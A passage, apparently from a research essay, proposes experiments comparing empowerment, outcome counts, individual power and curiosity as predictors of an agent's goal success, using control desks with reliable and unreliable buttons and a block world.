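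The choice of states matters because the predictors often agree. In a deterministic world where every outcome is equally likely to be the goal and the deadline equals the horizon, empowerment and a count of reachable outcomes are both certain to predict success, so the experiment would be uninformative. Unreliable actions make the two predictors differ, and a deadline longer than the horizon tests whether local influence predicts success at more distant goals.

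Consider three control desks in a room with four lamps. The first has two reliable buttons and the second has four that each work 70% of the time, as in the earlier comparison of two agents, and each button is meant to light a different lamp. The third has 16 perfectly reliable buttons, of which one lights a lamp and the other 15 turn a dial to different positions. The agent knows all the buttons, and its goal will be one of the four lamps. It has one press. The individual power in the table uses ζ = 2 and no discount for delay:

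| | Two reliable buttons | Four unreliable buttons | Sixteen buttons, one lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 4.00 |
| Possible outcomes | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Prediction error after practice (bits) | 0 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Individual power (bits) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Success with a random lamp | 50% | 70% | 25% |

The correct ranking puts the desk with four unreliable buttons first, the desk with two reliable buttons second, and the third desk last. Empowerment reverses this order. Counting outcomes also puts the third desk first, but correctly ranks the four unreliable buttons above the two reliable ones. Individual power correctly puts the third desk last, but ranks the two reliable buttons slightly above the four unreliable ones.

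If the goal could instead be any of the four lamps or 15 dial positions, the success rates would be about 11%, 15% and 84%. Empowerment would then rank the third desk correctly but still reverse the first two. The experiment therefore needs more than one distribution of goals. One set could come from asking people what they want done in a room like this, and another could be drawn evenly from everything the sensor can detect. If empowerment predicted success only for the second set, it would measure readiness for arbitrary demands but not for the ones people usually make.

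If the modeller knows which goals are being tested and how often the agent reaches each one, individual power with ζ at 1 and no discount will rank the states perfectly, because it is calculated from the same success rates it is meant to predict. For a fair comparison, someone would have to list the goals before seeing the ones being tested and estimate the agent's abilities from earlier trials. The comparison would then show how much less accurately individual power ranks the states when the list is incomplete or the model of the agent is wrong.

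Curiosity is hard to compare on the same terms. Prediction error ranks the second desk first, but only because that desk's buttons are unreliable. Learning progress is zero at all three desks once the agent has practised. Its supporters would say that its purpose is to help an agent acquire abilities, not to rank familiar states.

A second experiment could compare what the drives lead agents to learn and build. Four copies of an agent would spend the same number of steps in the same unfamiliar world. One would seek empowerment, one would seek learning progress, one would seek individual power over a list of likely goals, and one would act at random. All four would then receive the same goals. The block world would suit this test because an agent's actions there can leave it with a staircase or a one-block island. The random agent would provide the baseline that the lava trials lacked.

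Neither experiment needs a very large number of trials for each state. With 100 random goals at each desk, the standard error of the difference between success rates of 70% and 50% is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points would be clear. Testing many states and several kinds of world is more important, because a predictor can easily get three desks right by luck.

The strongest evidence for empowerment would be that it predicts success better than rival measures do. Among states with the same number of reachable outcomes and similar individual power, those with higher empowerment should have higher success rates on goals chosen after the measurements were made. If they don't, counting reachable outcomes would work as well as empowerment in predictable worlds, and in unpredictable worlds it would be worth writing a list of likely goals.
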